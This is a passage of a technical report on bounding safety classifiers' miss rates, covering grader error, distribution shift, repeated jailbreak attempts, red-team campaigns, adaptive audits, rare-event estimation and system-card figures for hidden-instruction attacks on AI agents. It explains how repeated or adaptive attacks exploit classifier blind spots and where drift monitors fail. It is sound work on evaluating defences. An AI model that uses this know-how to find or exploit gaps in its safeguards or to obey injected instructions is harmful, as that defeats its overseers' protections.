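| Prediction-powered inference | 0.35 to 0.44 | slightly above 90% |
| PPI++ | 0.27 to 0.30 | about 90% |

PPI++ clearly performed best, but the 40 to 50 human votes alone would have given an interval about 0.25 wide. The machine grades therefore seem to have added nothing, which is unsurprising because the graders' accuracy was often close to chance.

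The Rogan–Gladen correction still has one advantage over plain prediction-powered inference, which needs a random human-checked sample. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid when misses are more common in the human-checked sample than in the test, as long as the grader's error rates are the same in both. A tester can therefore collect known misses on purpose, whereas a random sample of 500 cases contains only about five misses at a 1 percent miss rate.

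### What a small human-checked sample allows

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that, with any unbiased correction of this kind, unlimited machine grading helps at most as much as multiplying the number of human labels by 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between human and machine grades on the same cases. The paper proves that this factor is at most 2 whenever the grader agrees with the true labels no more often than the system under test gets its own task right. In the main experiments, the factor stayed below 2 except when leading models graded a much weaker one.

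High agreement doesn't guarantee a large gain. The grader in the running example, with s at 70 percent and f at 0.5 percent, would agree with people on 99.2 percent of cases if the true miss rate were 1 percent. Yet r² is only about 0.41, because nearly all of that agreement is on cases without a miss. Unlimited grading would multiply the value of the human labels by at most 1.7.

Suppose a grader goes through a million cases and reports no misses, and people check 300 of them at random and also find none. The human checks give an upper bound of 0.99 percent. The other 999,700 grades can lower that bound only if the tester knows something about how many misses the grader overlooks. The 300 cases contain no evidence about this, because an excellent grader and one that never reports a miss could give the same results on them. To certify a miss rate of 0.1 percent this way, people would have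 to check 2,995 cases and find no misses.

### Harmless items labelled harmful

The test also records a miss when someone has labeled a harmless item as harmful and the classifier correctly lets it through. If 1 percent of the items in a test set are mislabeled this way, a classifier that makes no mistakes passes the 299-case test only 4.95 percent of the time, the same as a classifier with a true miss rate of 1 percent on a correctly labeled test set. The share of wrong labels therefore has to be well below the target miss rate.

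If the classifier also blocks harmless items mislabeled as harmful, the test counts them as correct detections. When they make up 10 percent of a 299-case set, only about 269 cases actually test for misses, and the chance of false certification rises to 6.7 percent. The developer needs 332 cases to compensate.

Developers naturally look for wrong labels among the recorded misses, since those are what keep the classifier from passing. But a reviewer who sees only misses can lower the count but not raise it, and will tend to decide borderline items in the developer's favor. Reviewers should relabel a mixture of blocked and allowed items without knowing which are which, ideally before the classifier runs.

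## Which population the bound covers, and what attackers change

A bound on the miss rate applies only to the population from which the tester drew the test cases, even if those cases are independent and correctly labelled. Once the classifier is in use, its users decide which harmful requests it receives, and some of them look for requests it misses.

### A clean test on the wrong population

Suppose a classifier misses every request about one kind of fraud and catches everything else. If that fraud makes up one in 10,000 items in the test population, the miss rate there is 0.01 percent, and the classifier has a 97 percent chance of getting through 299 random cases without a miss. If the same fraud makes up 90 percent of the harmful requests that users send, its miss rate on those requests is 90 percent. Kaur argues more generally that a test with no misses on one population puts no upper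 limit on the miss rate in another, because all the failures could be on cases that are rare in the first and common in the second. Testing more cases from the first population wouldn't help, because the miss rate there is very low.

This happens to real classifiers too. Llama Guard 3 has a much higher miss rate on AgentDojo, which *What Can Be Enforced?* attributes to the classifier's categories of harmful content only partly matching the ways an AI agent can break its rules.

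A tester can apply a bound to another population only with an assumption that links the two. If no kind of request is more than c times as common in use as in the test population, the miss rate in use is at most c times the rate in the test population. With c = 10, a 1 percent target in use requires a test rate below 0.1 percent, which takes 2,995 clean cases instead of 299. Testers can rarely justify a value for c, and no value is large enough if the test population lacks a kind of request that occurs in use.

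A developer can correct for some changes after certification, but the system may then answer fewer requests. *Available Guardrails* examines a system that sorts requests to a digital assistant and abstains when it is unsure. When the share of requests outside the system's scope rose to 30 percent, only 75 percent of its answers were correct. Reweighting for the new mix restored this to 93.5 percent, but the system then answered only 45.5 percent of requests. As in conformal calibration, reweighting can't help if the system starts making more errors on the same kinds of input. In that case, the developer needs new labels.

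### Benchmarks and real queries

Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Kaur measured similarity in two ways, first by the words in each text and then by a small language model's numerical representation of its meaning. Prompts within the benchmarks had a similarity of 0.18 on the first measure and 0.19 on the second. The similarity between benchmark prompts and user queries was only 0.057 and 0.055. The two benchmarks were also about as different from each other as from the user queries, so Kaur concludes that combining them doesn't represent real use.

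Kaur warns that ordinary traffic differs from attack traffic. A set of attacks could be far from ordinary use but close to what real attackers send, as its designers intend. Checking whether it resembles real attacks would take a large public collection of them. Kaur knows of none, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

The comparison is even less informative about a miss rate, which concerns only harmful requests. Most chatbot queries are harmless, so benchmark prompts would differ on average from the sampled queries even if they perfectly matched the harmful ones.

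### Three miss rates

A developer who reports a miss rate could mean any of three figures.

| Miss rate for | Who sends the requests | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful requests | People who ask directly and give up if blocked | Random sample of real harmful requests |
| Known attack types | People who reuse attacks that others found | Random sample from a collection of attacks |
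| A search for weaknesses | Someone who changes each request after seeing the last result | Repeated attempts by skilled testers |

The exact bounds apply to the rates for ordinary requests and known attacks because those rates are averages over a fixed population. An attacker's search has no fixed population, because each result influences what the attacker sends next. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, warns against combining results from single attempts, repeated attempts and long conversations into one measure of robustness unless the attacks, graders and sampling rules are the same.

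Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 shows how much more often attacks can succeed when an attacker searches for them instead of reusing known ones. The tests hide instructions in material that an AI agent reads, and an attack succeeds only if the agent obeys, so the results describe the whole system and not just a classifier. With a fixed collection of attacks from public competitions, the chance of success in coding tasks was 0.3 percent after 15 attempts. An automated attacker that had practised on the test scenarios against earlier models succeeded in 9.26 percent of single attempts. The two tests used different scenarios, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security".

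### What repeated attempts do

An attacker who can keep trying needs only one miss. If every attempt independently has a chance p of getting through, the chance of at least one miss in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

At a miss rate of 0.1 percent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1 percent chance per attempt, which makes the chance of at least one success about 60 percent after 90 attempts.

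| Miss rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

The zero-miss test uses the same formula, so to certify that an attacker has at most a 5 percent chance of success, a developer needs about 58.4 test cases without a miss for every attempt the attacker can make (ln 0.05 / ln 0.95). For 1,000 attempts, that is about 58,400 cases.

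But real attempts aren't independent, so the true chance can be lower or higher than the formula gives. It is lower if some requests get through much more easily than others. In the extreme case, 0.1 percent of requests always get through and the rest never do. Someone who picks one request at random and sends it 1,000 times has a 0.1 percent chance of success, rather than the 63 percent the formula gives.

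Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the cases in between. They draw each harmful request's chance of success from a beta distribution, as in the model for groups of similar prompts. The share of requests that have not yet succeeded then falls roughly as a power of the number of attempts, much more slowly than the exponential fall under independence. Suppose the average chance is 0.1 percent and the correlation between attempts on the same request is only 0.01. After 1,000 attempts on each request, 21 percent of requests will have succeeded at least once, and after 10,000 attempts, 37 percent.

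Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with 12 points for a simple baseline. They found that one attack did worse than another with one attempt but overtook it by the 15th attempt. They caution that the fitted values hold only for the requests and system they tested.

Anthropic's results also show strong dependence between attempts. The automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. With extra detectors for hidden instructions switched on, 2.05 percent of attempts succeeded. If the attempts had been independent and each had that chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 39 of the 40 scenarios, but it did so in only 18. Its successes were concentrated in the weaker scenarios, so the average rate understates the risk in those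 and overstates it in the rest.

An attacker who learns from each block can succeed more often than the formula predicts, because later attempts become more likely to succeed. A request that gets through once may then work nearly every time, and other people can copy it.

Anthropic points out that repeated attempts make an attacker more likely to be noticed. Suppose the miss rate is 0.1 percent per independent attempt and each blocked attempt carries a 1 percent chance that the provider closes the account. The attacker then has about a 9 percent chance of getting through before losing the account, however many attempts they planned. Opening new accounts would raise that chance.

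Nguyen and colleagues note that picking the most successful of many responses can also amplify a grader's false reports. A grader that wrongly reports a miss in 0.5 percent of cases has a 39 percent chance of doing so at least once in 100 attempts. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends reporting the success rate per attempt, the cumulative rate, how varied the attempts were, and what the tester did after an early success.

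### A campaign is one trial

In a red-team campaign, skilled testers try to find a system's weaknesses and adapt each prompt to earlier results. The prompts are neither independent nor drawn from one population, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial uses a different operator or random seed and carries nothing over from the first.

A campaign of 10,000 prompts that finds no weakness then counts as one clean test case. With one clean case, the exact 95 percent upper bound on the chance that such a campaign finds a weakness is 95 percent. Ten clean campaigns lower the bound to 26 percent, and 299 lower it to just under 1 percent.

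That bound describes the team's chance of finding a weakness, not whether one exists. A team that never finds anything would give every classifier a clean result. Kaur therefore calls for a positive control, which is a system with a known flaw, to test how often the team finds such flaws. For a safety classifier, the control could be a copy with a deliberately planted weakness. The tester also needs to know how often the team reports a weakness in an acceptable system.

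The table uses Kaur's illustrative rates. The last column shows how strongly the clean results favour an acceptable system over a flawed one. A factor of 9 means the clean results are nine times as likely if the system is acceptable as if it is flawed.

| Test without a reported weakness | Chance of a report if flawed | Chance of a report if acceptable | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 fixed prompts | 0.1% per prompt | 0.05% per prompt | 1.3 |
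| One campaign | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| Five campaigns | 90% | 85% | 7.6 |

At the rates in the first row, one clean campaign by a team that can tell good systems from bad ones provides as much evidence as about 4,400 fixed prompts. Five clean campaigns by a team that reports a weakness in almost every system provide less evidence than that one. If a team reported weaknesses in good and bad systems at the same rate, a clean result would provide no evidence, however high that rate was.

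Kaur says that AI developers routinely build suitable controls but almost never publish how often their testers succeed on them. One success on a control would also be too little evidence to estimate that rate. If a team found the planted weakness in nine of ten flawed systems, the exact 95 percent lower bound on its success rate would be 61 percent. Using 61 percent instead of 90 percent lowers the factor for a single clean campaign from 9 to 2.3. The factor drops further if the planted weakness was easier to find than a natural one.

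### Auditing with adaptive bets

In the adaptive audits of Zhou and colleagues, a failure mode is a group of inputs on which the system scores below a set threshold. The group must make up at least a stated share of all inputs, which was 5 percent in their experiments. The audit tests two opposed hypotheses:

- The model's hypothesis is that no failure mode exists.
- The auditor's hypothesis is that, within a budget of m cases, the auditor's strategy will settle on groups where the system fails.

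Rejecting the model's hypothesis means the system has a failure mode, while rejecting the auditor's hypothesis means only that the system passed this audit. The two hypotheses can't both be true, so each test can use the full 5 percent error allowance. But both can be false if a failure mode exists and the auditor doesn't find it.

Each hypothesis has its own e-process, and the audit ends when either e-process reaches 20. To test the model's hypothesis, the auditor picks a group, draws a random case from it and bets that the system fails there more often than the threshold allows. Zhou and colleagues compare four versions of this bet. The simplest always bets on the same failure rate, and another estimates the rate from earlier results. The other two are variants of these that divide the stake among all possible starting points. This helps an auditor who needs time to find a weak group, because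 losses on early bets use up only part of the stake.

The auditor's hypothesis is harder to test, because an auditor who has found nothing so far may still find a failure mode before the budget runs out. Zhou and colleagues prove that a test with a 5 percent error limit can't pass even a sound system before case m more than 5 percent of the time. The score for this hypothesis therefore starts at case m, with a bet that the system does better than the threshold.

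Their first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions and simulated systems whose chemistry accuracy was 92 to 96 percent in the sound version, 60 to 77 percent in the mildly flawed one and 25 to 40 percent in the worst. The threshold was 85 percent, the budget m was 40 cases, and each audit could use up to 250 cases. They ran every setting 100 times.

The adaptive auditor retrained a small model after every case to predict where the system would fail. It found the flaws far more often than auditors with sampling plans fixed in advance. The best betting strategy combined an estimated failure rate with a divided stake. An auditor who already knew where the flaw was could finish in 15 to 25 cases. No method reported a flaw in the sound system, but auditors with fixed plans often passed flawed ones. These passes were correct by the definition of the auditor's hypothesis, but a customer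 could easily take them as proof that the systems were sound.

The second experiment audited a language model that extracted 28 kinds of information, such as housing problems, from 81 clinical notes. The model agreed with human readers in 88 percent of 2,268 comparisons, but agreement ranged from 58 to 100 percent by category, and 11 categories fell below the 83 percent threshold. The adaptive auditor concentrated on the weak categories without being told which they were, with a correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor sampled it. The same kind of bet performed best, apart from an auditor with prior knowledge of a weak category. A third experiment, on a classifier of bird photographs with simulated errors, showed similar trends.

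A pass supports a general claim only if the auditor's strategy is consistent: whenever a failure mode exists, the groups it selects must eventually fall below the threshold. Random sampling combined with a model that learns where failures occur can satisfy this condition. Zhou and colleagues prove that, with a consistent strategy, as the budget grows without limit, the auditor's hypothesis becomes true exactly when the model's is false. But the theorem puts no bound on how many cases this takes, and an audit with a budget of 40 may end long before then. At a finite budget, a pass shows only that the groups selected from case m onward were not all failing. If the auditor writes the cases instead of drawing them from real traffic, the result also applies only to the kinds of cases the auditor can write.

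An adaptive audit can't estimate a classifier's average miss rate, because the auditor deliberately looks for hard cases. It doesn't estimate the miss rate in the worst group either. It also leaves out groups below the 5 percent cutoff, even though an attacker may need only one small group.

It doesn't reduce the number of cases needed to certify strict targets. In the running example, the threshold would be a 99 percent catch rate. If the auditor bets on 99.8 percent, a pass takes at least 373 clean cases from case m onward, as many as the ordinary e-process needs.

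### Are average rates still useful?

Someone who cares mainly about skilled attackers can reasonably dismiss a bound on an average miss rate. The average weights each weakness by how often it appears in the test population, but an attacker uses whichever weakness works. A classifier with a true miss rate of 0.01 percent can still have a request that gets through every time. A larger test would lower the bound without making that request harder to find.

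The average is the right figure for people who ask once and give up. If they send 100,000 harmful requests a month from the population the developer tested, a miss rate of 1 percent means that about 1,000 get through. Kaur also defends clean benchmark results for common harms. A run of 520 prompts with no harmful outputs is about 14 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5 percent as if it is 1 percent. For distinguishing these two rates, the clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure would be.

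Measuring the average miss rate repeatedly can also reveal decline. Safety classifiers get worse as the traffic they receive changes, according to *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026). Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 628 new harmful requests every month and raises an alarm after more than two misses. A classifier with a miss rate of 0.2 percent sets off a false alarm in 13 percent of months. If its miss rate rises to 1 percent, the alarm sounds in 95 percent of months, and at 2 percent it is almost certain to sound.

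Labelling that many requests is expensive, so researchers have looked for warning signs that need no labels. Sandoval and Topcu use a classifier's internal signals to estimate the chance that each decision is wrong, and watch those estimates for changes. The monitor in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) compares recent scores with earlier ones. It detected 86.8 percent of artificial changes in traffic, after about 40 steps on average. But a change in scores does not establish that accuracy has fallen, and mixed production traffic raised the monitor's false alarm rate more than fivefold unless Leong recalibrated it.

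Monitoring can also be slow to detect a small rise in errors when the inputs look the same. In *Available Guardrails*, 2,000 checks detected a 2.5 percent shift of this kind only 11.3 percent of the time.

The monthly miss rate can rise because the classifier has changed or because the requests have. To tell which, the developer can also rerun an old set of items. A faulty update to the classifier can change the results on the old set, while a new kind of attack affects only the fresh sample.

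## Targets too low to test directly

Certifying a miss rate below one in a million takes about 3 million independent harmful test cases without a miss. A target this low can be reasonable for severe harms. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) points out that a one-in-a-million behaviour can still occur thousands of times a day in a widely used model. Few developers could collect and label that many distinct harmful requests, so they need other evidence to replace most of the test cases. Engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear plants have had this problem for decades.

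### Why testing runs out

*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers aircraft software that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, the average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. A tester running 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

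Extrapolating from how the failure rate falls as faults are fixed doesn't help much either. Butler and Finelli took a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98 percent to 0.08 percent over six versions and assumed the trend would continue. Reaching a comparable target would mean removing about 17 faults, and finding the last one would take 42 years, even with tests running a thousand times faster than normal operation.

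Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with Bayesian methods. If the tester starts with no useful knowledge and the software runs for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A clean run therefore gives only even odds of another clean run of the same length. Counting test cases instead of hours gives almost the same result. After 3,000 clean cases, a classifier has about a 0.1 percent chance of getting through the next 3 million without a miss.

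Direct testing works for more modest targets. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) describes the test of a computer system that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The system went through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim that it fails at most once in 1,000. Handling all of them correctly would support that claim at 99.3 percent confidence.

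The reactor test also met two conditions that classifier tests rarely meet. The system resets after every shutdown, which makes the tests independent. The correct response to every simulated emergency is to shut down, so failures are easy to recognise. The mix of emergencies still has to match real operation. In an example by Bishop and Povyakalo, 3,000 tests without a failure give a 95 percent upper bound of 0.1 percent on the failure rate, but only six of those tests cover one rare kind of emergency. If that kind makes up 10.2 percent of real emergencies instead of 0.2 percent, the bound rises to 4 percent. Adding 300 tests of that kind would have kept it to about 0.22 percent.

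Driverless cars have a much stricter target. In the United States, human drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. The research organisation RAND calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, at 95 percent confidence, that they are at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing a fatality rate 20 percent lower than that of human drivers, allowing for some fatalities during the test, would take about 5 billion miles. A company can drive this far by operating a large commercial fleet, but it would then collect much of the evidence only after exposing the public to the risk.

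### How far a clean run can shift belief

A developer who can't certify a very low target may still hope that a clean test makes it more plausible. Kaur calculates by how much. Suppose a classifier's miss rate is either p or half of p. A clean run of n cases multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by the likelihood ratio

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

With 520 cases and candidate rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one from 50 to 43.5 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other rates.

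| Higher rate (the other is half of it) | Its probability after 520 clean cases | After 100,000 clean cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.8% | almost 0% |
| 0.1% | 43.5% | almost 0% |
| 0.01% | 49.3% | 0.7% |
| 0.001% | 49.9% | 37.8% |
| One in a million | 50.0% | 48.8% |

Halving the odds takes about 1.39/p clean cases, where p is the higher miss rate. Kaur assumes that no one could test more than 100,000 roughly independent cases, so a clean run can't halve the odds if p is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

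The shift would still be small if the alternative were a classifier that never misses, with 100,000 clean cases lowering the probability of a one-in-a-million miss rate only from 50 to 47.5 percent. When misses are rare, a single miss is much more informative than a clean run. With 520 cases and candidate rates of 0.01 and 0.005 percent, one miss nearly doubles the odds in favour of the higher rate, while a clean run lowers them by less than 3 percent.

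Kaur points out that a stricter scoring rule can make it practical to test a category, because it counts more events. For example, a tester could count every harmful request that scores close to the blocking threshold. The test would then bound the rate of near misses. If the count also includes actual misses, the test bounds the miss rate too, but the classifier has to be good enough to have very few near misses.

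### Starting from prior knowledge

Fewer test cases may be enough if a developer has good reasons to trust a classifier before testing it. The earlier objection to priors was that the party seeking the certificate would choose them. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, reduce this problem with conservative Bayesian inference. The developer states only one belief, such as 90 percent confidence that the failure rate meets a design goal. The method then uses the prior least favourable to the developer among all those that fit this belief.

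For a clean run, the least favourable prior puts 90 percent of the probability exactly at the design goal and 10 percent just above the target, because a clean run does the least to distinguish these two rates. Let θ be the developer's prior confidence, g the design goal and p* the target. After n clean cases, the probability that the target is met is at least

θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p*)^n]

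If driverless cars are designed to be a hundred times safer than human drivers, 90 percent prior confidence that they meet that goal reduces the required test driving from RAND's 275 million miles to 69 million. With only 10 percent prior confidence, the requirement rises to 476 million. The next table applies the formula to a classifier designed for a miss rate one hundredth of the target.

| Prior confidence in the design goal | Clean cases for a 1 percent target | Clean cases for one in a million |
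|---|---|---|
| 10% | 517 | 5.19 million |
| 50% | 296 | 2.97 million |
| 90% | 76 | 755,000 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

The result is a 95 percent probability, given the prior belief, that the target is met. This is different from a 95 percent confidence level. For the 1 percent target, prior knowledge can replace most of the test. For a target of one in a million, a developer who can run only 3,000 cases would need to be 94.99 percent confident before testing to reach 95 percent, so nearly all of the conclusion would come from the prior belief. No number of clean cases can support a claim stricter than the design goal, because the prior belief doesn't favour any rate below it.

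The 90 percent also needs a justification. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if n earlier products from the same process all met their goals, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes would justify 90 percent, but the developer would have to know that all eight earlier classifiers met goals that were also too strict to test. Zhao and colleagues suggest that confidence could come from a simple safety mechanism that engineers can verify by conventional methods, but those methods don't work on a neural network that judges the meaning of text.

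Updating a system also weakens the evidence that it is safe. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, and its maker is 99 percent sure that a new version is no worse. The new version then needs about 19 million fatality-free miles of its own. If the maker is only 80 percent sure, the new version needs about 170 million, more than the old version did. It needs more because its assessment relies on a belief about how the two versions compare, which is weaker than the direct confidence in the design goal used to assess the old version.

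### Oversampling the hard cases

Most cases in a random sample are requests that the classifier easily catches. With importance sampling, the tester draws more of the requests that the classifier is likely to miss and weights each miss to correct for this. The weight is the request's probability in the real population divided by its probability in the test.

Suppose one kind of request makes up a thousandth of all harmful requests, and the classifier misses 10 percent of these and nothing else. Its overall miss rate is 0.01 percent. A tester who draws 1,000 cases of this kind expects 100 misses and, by weighting each one by 1/1,000, can estimate the overall rate to within about 10 percent of its value. Random sampling would need about a million cases for the same precision.

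The saving depends on assuming that the classifier misses nothing elsewhere. If it also misses one in 10,000 of all other requests, its true miss rate is about twice the estimate, and the tester could not detect this from the 1,000 cases. To show that the miss rate on other requests is below 0.01 percent, the tester would need to test 29,956 of them without a miss, as in an ordinary test.

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested the method on language models solving school mathematics problems. They made about 100,000 versions of each of nine problems by changing names and numbers. Failures were highly concentrated. In one problem, the fraction 2/7 accounted for about 82 percent of the errors by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Their procedure starts with uniform sampling and repeatedly shifts towards values that have caused failures. In the best case, it needed 156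 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for the same precision.

Kim and colleagues knew the exact probability of every problem because they had defined the population themselves, but nobody knows these probabilities for real harmful requests. They also left out combinations of model and problem with too few observed failures for a reliable estimate. A developer who has never seen a miss also has too few failures for one.

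The same idea applies to a model's answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) altered a model's internal signals to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. This method could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. A developer could use it to test a classifier that screens answers, but only with access to the model's weights and a reliable grader.

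Each estimate also applies to only one fixed prompt. Rewording one harmful question raised the estimated probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 model would give a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A very low figure for one wording is therefore weak evidence of what users will encounter.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) identifies under-coverage as the main statistical danger. If the altered sampling makes some real failures rarer, they usually don't appear in the test, and the estimate is too low. When one does appear, its weight can be so large that it dominates the result. Kim and colleagues limit the weights by drawing some cases from the original population. If half come from that population, no weight can exceed 2, but an unknown kind of miss remains as hard to find as in an ordinary test half the size.

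Other methods approach a rare event in steps. The tester keeps the most severe tenth of the results, generates similar inputs, and repeats. After five rounds, the remaining group represents one in 100,000 of the original inputs, and if a tenth of it fails, the estimate is one in a million. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated the probability of extremely long answers this way with as few as 200 evaluations. They defined the prompt population artificially, using another model's vocabulary, and warn that their figures don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. A classifier's score could guide the steps, but the search can overlook a miss that doesn't resemble any low-scoring request found earlier.

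### Extrapolating from the upper tail

Even a test with no misses shows how close the classifier came to missing. Suppose the classifier scores one in 10 harmful items below 6, one in 100 below 5, and one in 1,000 below 4. If the pattern continues, one in a million will score below 1, so a threshold of 1 would give a miss rate of one in a million.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this approach to predict rare harmful answers. For each query, they measured the probability q that the model produces a particular harmful output, and converted it to a score ψ = −ln(−ln q), which rises with q. They then fitted a straight line through the ten highest scores:

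ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

Extending the line predicts the highest score in a much larger set of queries. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima, shows that many distributions have a tail of roughly this form.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the risk of the riskiest query in 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, the predicted probability was off by a factor of about 50 on average. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, while a 95 percent upper bound must be too low no more than 5 percent of the time. A developer can therefore use the method to find out that a problem is likely to appear at scale, but not as a replacement for a certificate.

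Angell and colleagues later tested a similar forecast using their own estimates of harmful answers. They split 7,725 reworded questions at random, used 30 percent to make the forecast, and found that it closely matched the worst cases among the rest. This is weak evidence that such forecasts hold for much larger sets, because the second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first and different wordings of the same question could fall in both.

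The forecasts assume that future queries come from the same population and that users don't adapt. Jones and colleagues tested them over at most three orders of magnitude and warn that the forecasts are sensitive to which ten queries happen to score highest. They can also be wrong when some failures have a separate cause. Suppose one in 10,000 harmful requests uses a code that the classifier can't read, so it always gets through. A sample of 1,000 has only a 9.5 percent chance of including one. If it includes none, the forecast could be a miss rate of one in a million, a hundredth of the true rate.

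### Stacking classifiers

A developer can run two classifiers and block whatever either of them flags. If each misses 1 percent of harmful items and their misses are independent, both miss the same item with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. In general, the pair's miss rate is

(first classifier's miss rate) × (share of those misses that the second also misses)

The second classifier misses 1 percent of the items that the first misses only if their misses are independent. With a correlation of 0.1, it misses 10.9 percent of those items, and the pair misses 0.109 percent overall, about eleven times the rate if the misses were independent. If both always miss the same items, the pair is no better than one classifier.

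Separately developed systems don't necessarily fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which different people wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. On average, a version failed on 0.07 percent of a million inputs, but the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder for every version. Suppose two classifiers each miss half of the hardest 1 percent of requests and about 0.5 percent of the others. Each has an overall miss rate of about 1 percent. Even if their misses are independent within each group, a quarter of the hard requests get past both, so the pair's miss rate is about 0.25 percent, 25 times the 0.01 percent found by multiplying their overall miss rates. Attackers can make this worse by looking for requests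 that both classifiers miss.

Testing the independence assumption takes about as many cases as testing the pair directly. To show that the second classifier misses less than 1 percent of what the first misses, the developer needs 299 harmful items that the first missed, and the second must catch all of them. If the first classifier's miss rate is 1 percent, finding those 299 takes about 29,900 harmful items. Testing the pair directly against a target of one in 10,000 takes 29,956 items with no misses.

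Stacking is still useful, because a second classifier can only reduce misses. Littlewood and Strigini report that diverse versions did improve reliability in experiments, but by much less than independence would imply. Stacking also causes more false alarms. Two classifiers that each block 1 percent of harmless requests could together block up to 2 percent.

### When to drop the number

By the rule of three, a developer whose classifier misses none of 30,000 independent, correctly labelled cases can claim with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below one in 10,000. Claiming a lower rate without testing more cases requires an extra assumption, and is reasonable only if the developer can justify that assumption without relying on the claim itself. For example, importance sampling can support a lower rate if the developer knows the population and can rule out misses outside the oversampled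 area. If the only support is that two classifiers seem different or that a line fits ten scores, the developer should report the bound from the test instead.

Other industries have handled targets too low to test directly in different ways. Littlewood and Strigini quote a certification guideline for aircraft software that sets no numerical limit on software errors, because no available method could estimate them with enough confidence. It relies on good development practice and documentation instead. British nuclear guidance allowed numerical estimates, but safety analysts could never assume that critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that need greater safety add separate protection.

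Littlewood and Strigini criticise the aviation approach because following good practice falls far short of showing that software achieves the required failure rate. They see more promise in designing the surrounding system so that it doesn't depend on near-perfect software. For an AI developer, this could mean limiting who can use a dangerous capability, or blocking a whole topic instead of trying to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Kaur recommends stating openly that clean tests can't certify a category this rare, and naming the evidence that does support the safety claim. The developer shouldn't turn that evidence into a one-in-a-million figure by multiplying guesses for each safeguard, since this would again assume that the safeguards fail independently.

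## What published safety evaluations report

AI companies publish most of their safety results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. These often leave out information needed to calculate a valid bound, such as the number of cases, what counts as one trial, or the rule for when to stop testing.

### Counts in a recent system card

The table lists eight results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September 2026. The last column gives the exact one-sided 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate if all the cases were independent. For the election and coding rows, the number of failures is calculated from the published percentage.

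| Test | Classifiers on? | Cases | Failures | Margin given in the text | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful cyber requests | yes | not stated | apparently none | none | unknown |
| Harmful election requests, direct access | no | 300 | 1 | ±0.66 points | 1.57% |
| Harmful election requests, chat product | no | 300 | 0 | none | 0.99% |
| Malicious coding requests | no | 610 | 59 | none | 11.9% |
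| Hidden-instruction benchmark | yes | 7,124 | 5 | none | 0.15% |
| Automated attacker, chat questions | yes | 200 | 2 | none | 3.1% |
| Automated attacker, computer use | yes | 2,800 | 2 | none | 0.22% |
| Known attacks on a browser agent | yes | 1,100 | 0 | none | 0.27% |

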